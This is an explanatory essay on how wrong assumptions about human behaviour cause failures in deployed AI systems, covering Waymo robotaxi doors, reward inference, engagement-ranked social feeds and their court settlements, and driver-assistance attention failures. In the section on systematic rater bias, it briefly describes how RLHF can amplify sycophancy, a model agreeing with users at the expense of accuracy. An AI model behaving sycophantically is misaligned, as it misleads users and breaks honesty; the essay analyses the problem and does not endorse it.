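# How wrong built-in models of human behavior cause failures in deployed AI systems

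## What a built-in model of human behavior is

Many AI systems work only if people behave in a certain way, and some fail because people behave differently. For example, Waymo's robotaxis cannot shut their own doors, and a car stays where it is if a departing passenger leaves one ajar (Euronews, *Waymo turns to humans to close robotaxi doors to keep vehicles moving*, 2026). Waymo has therefore paid gig workers as much as $24 a door to close them (Gioino, *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid*, 2026).

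The service depends on the assumption that riders close the door behind them. An assumption like this, about how people behave given what they want, know and can do, is called a human model. It can be written down or implied by the design.

Some models of human behavior are explicit, written as a formula in the code. A program that learns a person's tastes from their choices, for instance, needs an equation linking tastes to choices. Other models are implicit in a design that works only if people act a certain way, whether or not anyone has stated that assumption. Waymo's cars, for example, depend on riders closing the doors.

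Implicit models are harder to check because they are often unstated. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), tries to state the assumptions behind one common design, in which a person reviews a machine's decisions. Organizations that use this design tend to assume that the reviewer knows what to do, is able to do it, has the authority to overrule the machine, intends to protect the people affected, and judges independently of the machine's suggestion. The paper gives cases in which each of these assumptions turned out to be false.

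Training can also give a system an implicit model of human behavior without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to predict how people choose between gambles, such as a sure $5 against an even chance of $10. They used 9,831 such problems, each with choices from at least 15 people. When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. Real people's choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what the humans had done. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may predict better, but their developers would have to test them to find out. *Social Priors* (2026) argues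 that a language model's expectations about its users affect how far it trusts and cooperates with them, and that standard evaluations are unlikely to reveal this because they typically hold the user fixed.

### What designers use human models for

A model of human behavior has up to three uses. It lets a system infer what people want, as when a program treats a purchase as a sign of what the buyer likes. It lets a system predict what people will do, as when a self-driving car estimates whether a pedestrian will step into the road. It also lets a designer count on people to perform a task, such as supervising the machine or closing a door.

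Mistakes are easier to notice in some of these jobs than in others. A wrong prediction about a pedestrian shows up within seconds. A wrong assumption that a supervisor is paying attention may go unnoticed for months, until the machine errs. A wrong inference about what someone wants may never be noticed, because nobody can observe the want directly to check the inference.

A model that is bad at one task can also look good at another. When GPT-4o predicted step by step which gambles people would choose, its predictions correlated at only 0.61 with their real choices. But when Liu and colleagues had it infer people's preferences from their choices, its inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers. This seems to be because people also overestimate how rational others are. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the inferences are accurate, since GPT-4o and the human observers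 could be making the same mistake.

### What a human model can get wrong

A model of human behavior can be wrong about people's goals, information, options, attention, skill, or good faith, or about how any of these changes over time.

Even when people state a goal, it may not reflect what they need. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) describes a user who is burnt out, does not realize it, and asks an AI system for help with low productivity. A system that takes the request as the goal addresses the low productivity but not the burnout causing it.

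A model that is wrong about what people know or which options they consider can misjudge what they want. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on learning human values from behavior, consider someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes this person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they notice. If a robot's model includes a cheaper, fuller packet among the options the shopper considered, the robot will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) points out that someone crossing a city may choose between walking and a taxi without ever thinking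 of borrowing a friend's bicycle, so taking the taxi is poor evidence that they like taxis.

Attention and skill matter most when a person has a task to perform. A driver whose car does the steering may stop watching the road, and the US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot centered on this possibility. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes people who steer a robotic arm badly because they don't know the controls, which leads the robot to infer the wrong goal.

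People can fail to act in good faith because they intend to cheat, but also for more ordinary reasons. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, generated debt notices for welfare recipients, and staff were formally responsible for reviewing them. According to the EDPS, many employees passed the notices along without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

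Finally, a model that was right last year may be wrong now because people's preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a formal framework in which a person can value the same event differently at different times, and the AI system itself may cause the change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) covers a milder case, in which a person is still learning what they like. Their early choices follow a rough estimate of their own preferences, and the estimate improves with experience.

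The categories overlap. The peanut shopper lacked an option because of where their attention went, and one could file the case under either.

### Reward functions and Boltzmann rationality

Researchers have specified human models most precisely for inferring what people want. They represent a person's wants as a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. Reward inference means working out that function from the person's choices, demonstrations or ratings. When the evidence is a record of actions, this is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward function to actions. Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that a human model is unavoidable here, because behavior reveals nothing about preferences without an assumption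 about how preferences lead to behavior.

The earliest work assumed that people act optimally, which leaves no room for a slip. The field soon moved to Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of value times a constant, β. If a person with reward function $r$ picks from a set of options $C$, the probability of picking option $c$ is

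$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The constant β is the rationality parameter. When it is zero the person chooses at random, and as it grows toward infinity the person always picks the best option. With only two options the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta \times \text{gap})}$$

where the gap is the difference between their two values.

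The formula's popularity is reasonable, because it is simple and covers demonstrations, comparisons and corrections. Cundy and Filan also cite a theoretical justification, which is that it describes the best someone can do if they start out indifferent and have limited energy to spend on finding out which option is better. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that the formula remains the standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a predictor of human ratings scores highly. The casual treatment of β is less defensible. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that much earlier work either fixed β by rule of thumb or left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1.

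An observer who assumes the wrong β will misjudge how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose, for example, that a person values one option at 2 and another at 1, and that β is 1. The gap is 1, so the person picks the better option with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Suppose an observer records that 73% but believes that β is 3. To produce the same percentage, 3 times the gap must equal 1, so the observer concludes that the gap is one third.

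The observer still knows which option the person prefers and predicts the 73% exactly. The mistake appears only when the size of the gap matters. Suppose providing the better option has an additional drawback of 0.5 on the same scale. The person's gain of 1 outweighs that drawback, but the observer estimates the gain at one third and decides against providing the option.

### Misspecification, and why more data does not cure it

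Even with a million more recorded choices, the observer would still estimate the gap at one third. The human model is misspecified, meaning that the true behavior lies outside what it allows, so more data does not correct the error. With β fixed at 3, the model predicts that a person with a gap of 1 will pick the better option 95% of the time. The real person does so 73% of the time, and because the observer can adjust only the gap, it fits that rate by lowering the gap to one third.

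Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* describes the general statistical version of this problem. A model is misspecified if no setting of its adjustable numbers matches the true pattern, as when someone fits a straight line to points that lie on a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the points came from, and it is inaccurate elsewhere no matter how many points there are. More data does help with overfitting, the more familiar problem, in which a model fits noise because it has too little data.

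An extra difficulty in reward inference, as in the 73% example, is that a program can predict behavior well with the wrong reward function. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program that infers that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A program that infers the goal but gets a few details wrong could easily predict fewer days correctly.

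Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes, and random mistakes average out over enough people. But many human errors lean in one direction. Horter and colleagues use the Linda problem, a well-known psychology experiment, as an example. People read that Linda was a philosophy student who cared about discrimination, then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

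The formula cannot represent this, because as long as β is not negative, it never gives the better of two options less than a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose 80% of raters choose the wrong answer and β is 1. The program will infer that the wrong answer is worth more, by about 1.4. More ratings would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports the point with a theoretical analysis of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. In the analysis, the problem persists even with unlimited rating data because it lies in the preferences that raters express.

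More data can make the inferences worse for a while. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last possible day. One inference program allowed only for random error. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to Alice not caring about finishing. A second program also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give outsized weight to immediate costs and rewards, and it never assigned that conclusion a high probability.

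The trouble comes from modeling irrationality wrongly, rather than from irrationality itself. An observer who knows that a person is short-sighted can interpret their behavior quite well. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared two programs that made inferences about simulated people with various biases. One had the correct model of each bias, and the other always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the differences between the biases did.

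Skalse and Abate think a human model without misspecification is unrealistic outside some very narrow domains, and Hong and colleagues also expect never to have a perfect one. Theorems about how much error reward inference can tolerate include both encouraging and discouraging results.

### When a failure counts as a human-model failure

A failure is a human-model failure if the system did what its designers intended and would have worked had people behaved as the designers assumed. The open doors meet both conditions, because a car that stays parked while a door is open is working properly, and it would have left on time had the rider closed the door. Plenty of AI systems fail around people for reasons unrelated to a human model.

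The San Francisco power outage that immobilized many Waymo cars does not qualify as a failure caused by a wrong model of human behavior. Gioino reports that, according to Waymo, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in a day, but they sent requests to confirm what they were seeing faster than the service could answer them. The resulting delays added to congestion. In Waymo's account, the failure did not depend on riders or other drivers doing something unexpected.

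In mixed cases, the test applies to each part of the system separately. The EDPS discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM product that recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsuitable for the patient. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch these errors, but many oncologists lacked the time or understanding to do so. The bad recommendations were a technical fault, but the safeguard failed because it relied on a wrong model of how oncologists would behave.

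The test should require a specific assumption that the design depended on, and evidence that people departed from it. Otherwise it is too easy to pass, since almost any system would work if people were perfect. The assumption need not be wrong about most people. 404 Media's *Waymo Is Getting DoorDashers to Close Doors on Self Driving Cars* quotes a joint statement in which Waymo and the delivery company DoorDash call an open door a "rare event". That may well be true, but each door left open still strands a car.

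The test also doesn't show whether the people or the system should change. A Waymo spokesperson said the company was concentrating on "educating and informing our riders", which would bring riders' behavior closer to the model. Euronews reports that the companies also expect future Waymo vehicles to have automated doors, so the service would no longer need riders to remember to close them.

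## Recommender systems that treat clicks as preferences

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. Good choices depend on what the person wants, and usually the only plentiful evidence of that is what the person did before. Designers therefore build in a model of human behavior in which people engage with what they value. Platforms record clicks but rarely have data on whether people were glad afterwards that they clicked.

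### From clicks to rankings and back

Most of these systems run in a cycle. On a social media feed the steps are roughly as follows:

1. The platform logs what users do, such as which posts they like, answer, share or linger on.
2. A program trained on the log predicts how likely a given user is to do each of these things with each new post.
3. The system combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of the feed.
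4. The user reacts to the posts in the feed, and mostly to those near the top.
5. The platform adds these reactions to the log and retrains the program, and the cycle starts again.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives Twitter (now X) as an example. In April 2023, its ranking relied on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. According to reports from December 2021, TikTok's system predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

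The cycle serves users well if two assumptions hold. The first is that engagement reveals what users value, an idea economists call revealed preference. People who keep watching videos they regret contradict this assumption. The second is that users' preferences are fixed and don't depend on what the system shows them, so that each round of data measures the same thing again. This assumption fails when a feed changes a person's tastes.

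### Why longer sessions can be worth less

A platform that treats time spent as value can pick the worse feed for a user. In a hypothetical example, feed A holds a user for 60 minutes, 20 of which she finds worthwhile, and feed B holds her for 30 minutes, 25 of which she finds worthwhile. A system that maximizes minutes picks feed A. But if each worthwhile minute adds one unit of value and each other minute subtracts half a unit, because she could have spent it on something better, feed A is worth 20 − (40 × 0.5) = 0 and feed B is worth 25 − (5 × 0.5) = 22.5.

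Even without the half-unit penalty, so that the other minutes count as zero, feed B is still better for her, by 25 to 20. Feed A is better only if each of the other minutes is worth more than a seventh of a worthwhile one. Ranking by minutes gives them much more weight than that, because it counts every minute equally.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses an analogy to explain why someone might stay on a platform for 40 minutes that they don't value. It compares the platform to the host of a party. A guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips may want more, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it in either case.

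Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model splits the user into two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" is deliberate and weighs the whole session against other uses of the time. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability $p$, which the model defines as the content's "moreishness". If the item appeals, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue.

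System 2 gets an average value of $\bar v$ from each item for as long as its interest lasts, and after each item there is a probability $q$ that the interest continues. Each item also uses up time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere. A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, the user gains $\bar v - W$ per item. In the second, system 2 has had enough, but the user carries on for as long as system 1 finds each item appealing. This phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and the user loses $W$ on each of them. The average session length $T$ and the average net value $S$ are therefore

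$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and the user stays away if $S$ would be negative.

Raising $p$ or $q$ makes sessions longer. Raising $p$ always makes the user worse off, but raising $q$ makes the user better off when the content is worth the time it takes. The table uses invented numbers, with $\bar v = 2$ and $W = 1$.

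| Content | Items the user wants | Further items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0$) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish ($q = 0.9$, $p = 0.9$) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer ($q \approx 0.947$, $p = 0$) | 19 | 0 | 19 | 19 |

Either change would increase the average session from 10 items to 19, but one would nearly double the value to the user and the other would remove 90% of it. Boltzmann rationality cannot represent the user of the moreish feed, who continues 90% of the time even though stopping would be better.

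If the platform makes the content slightly more moreish, pushing $p$ above 10/11, the user's expected loss exceeds the expected gain and the user stops visiting. The platform's engagement figures improve up to that point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. They think this explains why some heavy users abruptly quit.

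The platform's only goal in this model is to make its users happy, so its mistake comes entirely from its assumptions about human behavior. The model therefore implies that a platform without advertisements could make the same mistake, although critics often blame advertising. A browser plug-in that re-ranked the feed for the user could also make it, if it had only the user's behavior to learn from.

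One objection is that the model treats system 2's judgment as what the user really wants. Someone who thinks idle enjoyment has some value would rate the second phase higher. Kleinberg and colleagues don't regard all moreish content as bad. In one of their examples, content becomes more enjoyable as it becomes more moreish, and engagement and value rise together for a while before they diverge. The model cannot show where real platforms are on that curve, and finding out requires asking users what they think of their feeds.

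### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets shuffled together and reported how each one made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

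The chronological tweets control for whom people follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets under either system, so only the difference between the two sets is evidence about the ranking's effect.

Overall, participants wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the engagement-based ranking increased the time people spent on the platform, so more time on Twitter did not mean that people were getting the political tweets they said they wanted.

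The tweets that the algorithm selected also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more hostile toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations), and after reading them, people felt worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

The researchers, too, made a wrong prediction about people. Readers reported that the algorithm's tweets left them happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back, and people presumably come back to what makes them feel good.

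These effects are mostly modest, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%) than Twitter users in a national survey. They also rated every tweet in turn, which people don't normally do while scrolling. Still, the researchers had registered their main hypotheses and research questions in advance, and the results for the tweets' content were similar when the language model GPT-4 labeled the tweets in place of the readers.

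### What engagement gets right and surveys get wrong

Engagement data are still worth using despite the audit's findings. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, and engagement data exist for every user and nearly every post, while survey answers and clicks on buttons such as "Do not recommend" are comparatively rare. A system that ignored behavior altogether would have to rely on something like recency, popularity or chance.

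Milli and colleagues also took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and built an alternative feed from the ten the person said they wanted most. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, and it made readers happier. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new feed showed less hostility toward the reader's own side but about as much toward the other side.

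The new feed succeeded if the goal is to give people what they say they want, but it did worse than the algorithm it replaced if the goal includes exposing them to opposing views. However, the pool of tweets was small and engagement metrics had selected about half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from. A variant that broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

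Surveys also assume that people know what they want and report it accurately. Participants who answer the same questions about twenty tweets get tired, and attention checks detect only some of this fatigue. Readers may misjudge an author's tone because of their own politics. People may also describe the tastes they would like to have rather than the ones they have. Chatbot developers who rely on thumbs-up ratings face a similar problem.

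The more promising proposals combine several kinds of evidence. Milli and colleagues describe a method that gives weight to passive behavior, such as lingering on a post, only to the extent that it predicts what users say they want. Another proposal is to measure when users return to the platform. This fits well with the two-system model, in which the impulsive system determines how long a session lasts and the deliberate system determines whether it starts. But return visits are also imperfect evidence, since people can open an app out of habit.

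### How the cycle biases what a system learns

Even if every click sincerely expressed what the user values, the feedback loop could still mislead the system, because users can only click on what they see. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates this with two film viewers, one who likes drama and horror and one who likes drama and science fiction. The system happens to recommend a drama to each of them first, and both rate it highly. It infers that both like drama and recommends more of it. They rate those films highly too, so the system never gets evidence that their tastes differ.

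Suppose a system fills 90 of 100 slots with drama and 10 with science fiction, and a viewer clicks on half of the dramas and 80% of the science fiction. The log then contains 45 clicks on drama and 8 on science fiction. A system that measures preference by the number of clicks will rate drama far above science fiction, even though this viewer prefers science fiction, and will fill even more slots with drama.

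*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated whole communities going through this cycle. Each community had 100 users with fixed tastes, and ten new items arrived in every round. Users chose items partly for their value and partly for their place in the list. To be chosen, an item in tenth place had to look about six times as valuable as the top item. Users knew, on average, 98% of an item's value to them before they chose.

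The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with two extremes, one that recommended at random and an ideal one that knew everyone's true tastes. The four recommended, respectively, what was popular, what matched a user's profile, what the user's friends had chosen, and what a statistical analysis of everyone's past choices suggested.

To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. Some overlap is desirable, because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers counted only the overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produced.

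When Chaney and colleagues trained a recommender once and left it alone, the excess overlap was small and soon faded. When they retrained it after every round, the excess kept growing without a corresponding gain in value to users. This happened with every recommender except the random one. The results were similar when they paired users at random, and the popularity-based system made the community most uniform. Users who got less value than the ideal recommender would have given them tended to be the ones whose choices had converged most. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may lose out because the system represents them poorly.

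Users' tastes were fixed in these simulations, so only their behavior converged. A platform would have trouble recognizing this from its logs, because converging tastes would produce similar records.

The usual way of testing a recommender can hide the problem. Researchers often check how well a new system predicts a held-back part of a log. But the old recommender influenced that log, so the test favors new systems that resemble the old one. Chaney and colleagues warn that this could affect MovieLens, a widely used collection of film ratings from a website that itself recommends films.

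### Correcting for what the system chose to show

Krauth and colleagues propose a correction called the causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL). It estimates how a user would respond to an item if the system showed it regardless of what it had already inferred about that user. CAFL reweights existing data using the known probability that the system would show each item, so it doesn't require random recommendations, which would make the service much worse.

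In the film example, each response to a drama gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each response to a science fiction film gets a weight of 1/0.1. The 45 clicks on drama become 50 and the 8 clicks on science fiction become 80, which matches the viewer's real click rates. CAFL applies this principle to the training data, so a platform can add it to many existing systems by changing how much each data point counts.

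Simple weighting fails when the system had no chance of showing an item, because the weight would be infinite. This is common, since many services never recommend the same thing twice to the same person. CAFL avoids the problem by using responses from other rounds in which the system could have shown the item. It assumes that a user responds to an item in the same way at any time, that recommending one item doesn't affect ratings of others in the same round, and that every item had some chance of being shown to every user at some point. The last assumption is hard to meet for a service that always shows its top prediction.

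In simulations, CAFL produced better predictions than earlier corrections, and it reduced homogenization where the feedback loop had caused it. The researchers built the test environments and simulated the users, so these results show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold. The most doubtful assumption is that users' responses stay the same. Krauth and colleagues outline an extension for tastes that change over time, but in it the change depends on the date, not on what the system has recommended. The correction also treats each response as a true sign of preference, so a video that someone regrets watching still counts in its favor.

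### Do feeds change the people who use them?

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real users. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active X users in the United States to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest had been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

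Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

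The accounts people followed may explain the asymmetry. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists, and people who switched to it began following more conservative activists. Turning the algorithm off would not undo those follows. In a smaller group who let the researchers record their feeds, even the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

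This is the best evidence here against treating users' choices as independent of what a system shows them. Platforms and researchers both tend to interpret a follow as a deliberate choice. In the Twitter audit, Milli and colleagues used the accounts people followed as their baseline and acknowledged that years of algorithmic recommendations might have influenced it. The X experiment suggests that this concern was justified, in which case the audit may understate the ranking's effect over time.

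People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they may respond to the algorithm differently from other users, a weakness that randomization couldn't remove. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits without changing the result, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or their well-being. The lack of an effect on well-being counts against the idea that extra engagement means users are better off, though it gives no sign of harm either.

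Earlier field studies had mostly found no political effects. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Engagement fell and the political content of the feeds changed, but users' political attitudes did not. Gauthier and colleagues argue that we should expect this result when an algorithm is switched off after it has influenced whom people follow. They also cite a recent experiment on X in which a browser extension moved hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down the feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing party.

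The evidence is weaker for "rabbit holes", the idea that recommendations lead people step by step to extreme content. People usually suspected YouTube of this. According to Milli and colleagues, later studies found that people often reach extreme channels through links on other sites and through channels they already subscribe to, which suggests that they were looking for such content. Gauthier and colleagues likewise cite studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only what fits their views. The finding about subscriptions is less reassuring after the X experiment, because a recommendation may have led to the subscription. But YouTube may not work as X does, and links from other sites are harder to attribute to the recommender.

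### Court cases and changes to feeds

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide whether design choices of this kind had harmed a user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm to her, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The jurors awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July.

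US law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without waiting for the viewer to choose it. Kleinberg and colleagues compare autoplay to a host who automatically refills the bowl. They point out that the effect depends on what is in the bowl, since refilling a salad bowl does little harm. Autoplay may therefore be harmful only on some feeds.

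This was a human-model failure if the company wanted to benefit its users and used viewing time to measure benefit, because the design would have worked for people who only watched what they valued. If the company just wanted viewing time, its human model was accurate and the fault lay in its goal. The evidence made public so far does not settle which was the case. EPIC, a US privacy group, says that state governments suing Meta relied heavily on internal research showing that the company understood the risks to minors. Meta denied the states' allegations.

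A single verdict under appeal cannot settle how much harm these designs do, and further trials may not add much soon. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial* (Bansal, 2026) describes a series of settlements in cases that courts had selected as tests for thousands of others. TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap all settled with two teenage plaintiffs that autumn, Meta and Snap within days of each other. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor whom Bansal interviewed, thinks the companies have decent defenses because it is hard to show that a specific feature caused a particular person's harm. But he thinks they don't want to risk making this argument to a jury.

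In the largest settlement, reached in August 2026, Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers, without admitting wrongdoing, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can raise. Meta will block access overnight and hide like counts by default. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose an unpersonalized chronological feed. EPIC notes that about 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube adopting matching restrictions and making their own payments. An independent auditor will check compliance, and most of the obligations will last ten years, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

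Meta can apply the time limit without working out what teenagers value. The limit caps the second phase of the sessions Kleinberg and colleagues describe, but it also cuts off any worthwhile viewing after two hours. The chronological feed will help only those who use it, and most participants in the X experiment were on the default feed when the study began. The settlement partly addresses this by letting parents make the chronological feed the default. For teenagers who have used Instagram for years, that feed will still show posts from accounts they follow, including any they first found through the algorithm.

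## Driver assistance that relies on an attentive driver

Driver assistance, unlike a recommender system, needs a person to do part of the work. A car with partial automation (Level 2) steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road for hazards and takes over whenever the automation fails.

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. It combines Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane, with a cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford's BlueCruise does much the same, and it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also obey traffic signals and change lanes. Despite its name, FSD is partial automation, and the driver has to supervise it.

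### The hazards left to the driver

This division of labor can leave the driver with the hazards that the car handles worst. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board report, gives an example. Above 65 mph, the cruise control in the Ford cars it examined does not slow down for a stopped vehicle if the sensors have never detected that vehicle moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car at high speeds and long distances, and sudden unnecessary braking endangers the traffic behind.

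A separate system, automatic emergency braking, can still respond to a stopped car. But Ford told the investigators that it would not expect any current system of this type to detect one with enough confidence to brake at night and at highway speed. In those conditions, the driver is the main safeguard, and perhaps the only one. Ford's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but it does not specifically state that the cruise control will not respond to stopped vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph.

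The driver also has little time to react. At 75 mph a car travels 110 feet per second, so someone who looks away for five seconds covers 550 feet without seeing the road.

The design therefore assumes that a person with almost nothing to do will keep watching and react within seconds. Decades of research in several industries contradict this. According to the NTSB, people are poorly suited to monitoring automation and easily become complacent. Their minds sometimes wander, and sometimes they deliberately misuse the system, like the Tesla driver in an earlier crash in Mountain View, California, who was playing a game on his phone. Even people paid to watch can fail to do so, as the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018 showed.

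Improving the automation can make drivers less attentive. The NTSB cites a study in which drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving when they used a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than when they used an older one from the same manufacturer. Each uneventful trip is some evidence that the car can manage alone, so a driver who learns from experience will tend to watch less. The NTSB also cites a survey in which owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while driving when the system was on, and that they thought doing so was safer then.

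### The Autopilot investigation

The largest public collection of evidence on what happens when drivers stop watching comes from EA22002, an investigation of Autopilot that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran from June 2022 to April 2024. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, according to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

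Investigators excluded 489 of these crashes because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was unrelated to the investigation. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without realizing it.

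The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, for example, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

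These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks but still missed hazards in plain view.

The numbers cover only crashes, not the times when a driver using Autopilot noticed a hazard and braked. People who drive without automation also hit things they should have seen. Comparing crash rates would help, but NHTSA thought Tesla's data too incomplete for that. Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. The crash rates Tesla publishes for driving with and without Autopilot typically count the same restricted set of crashes. The investigation therefore doesn't rule out that Autopilot prevents more crashes than it contributes to.

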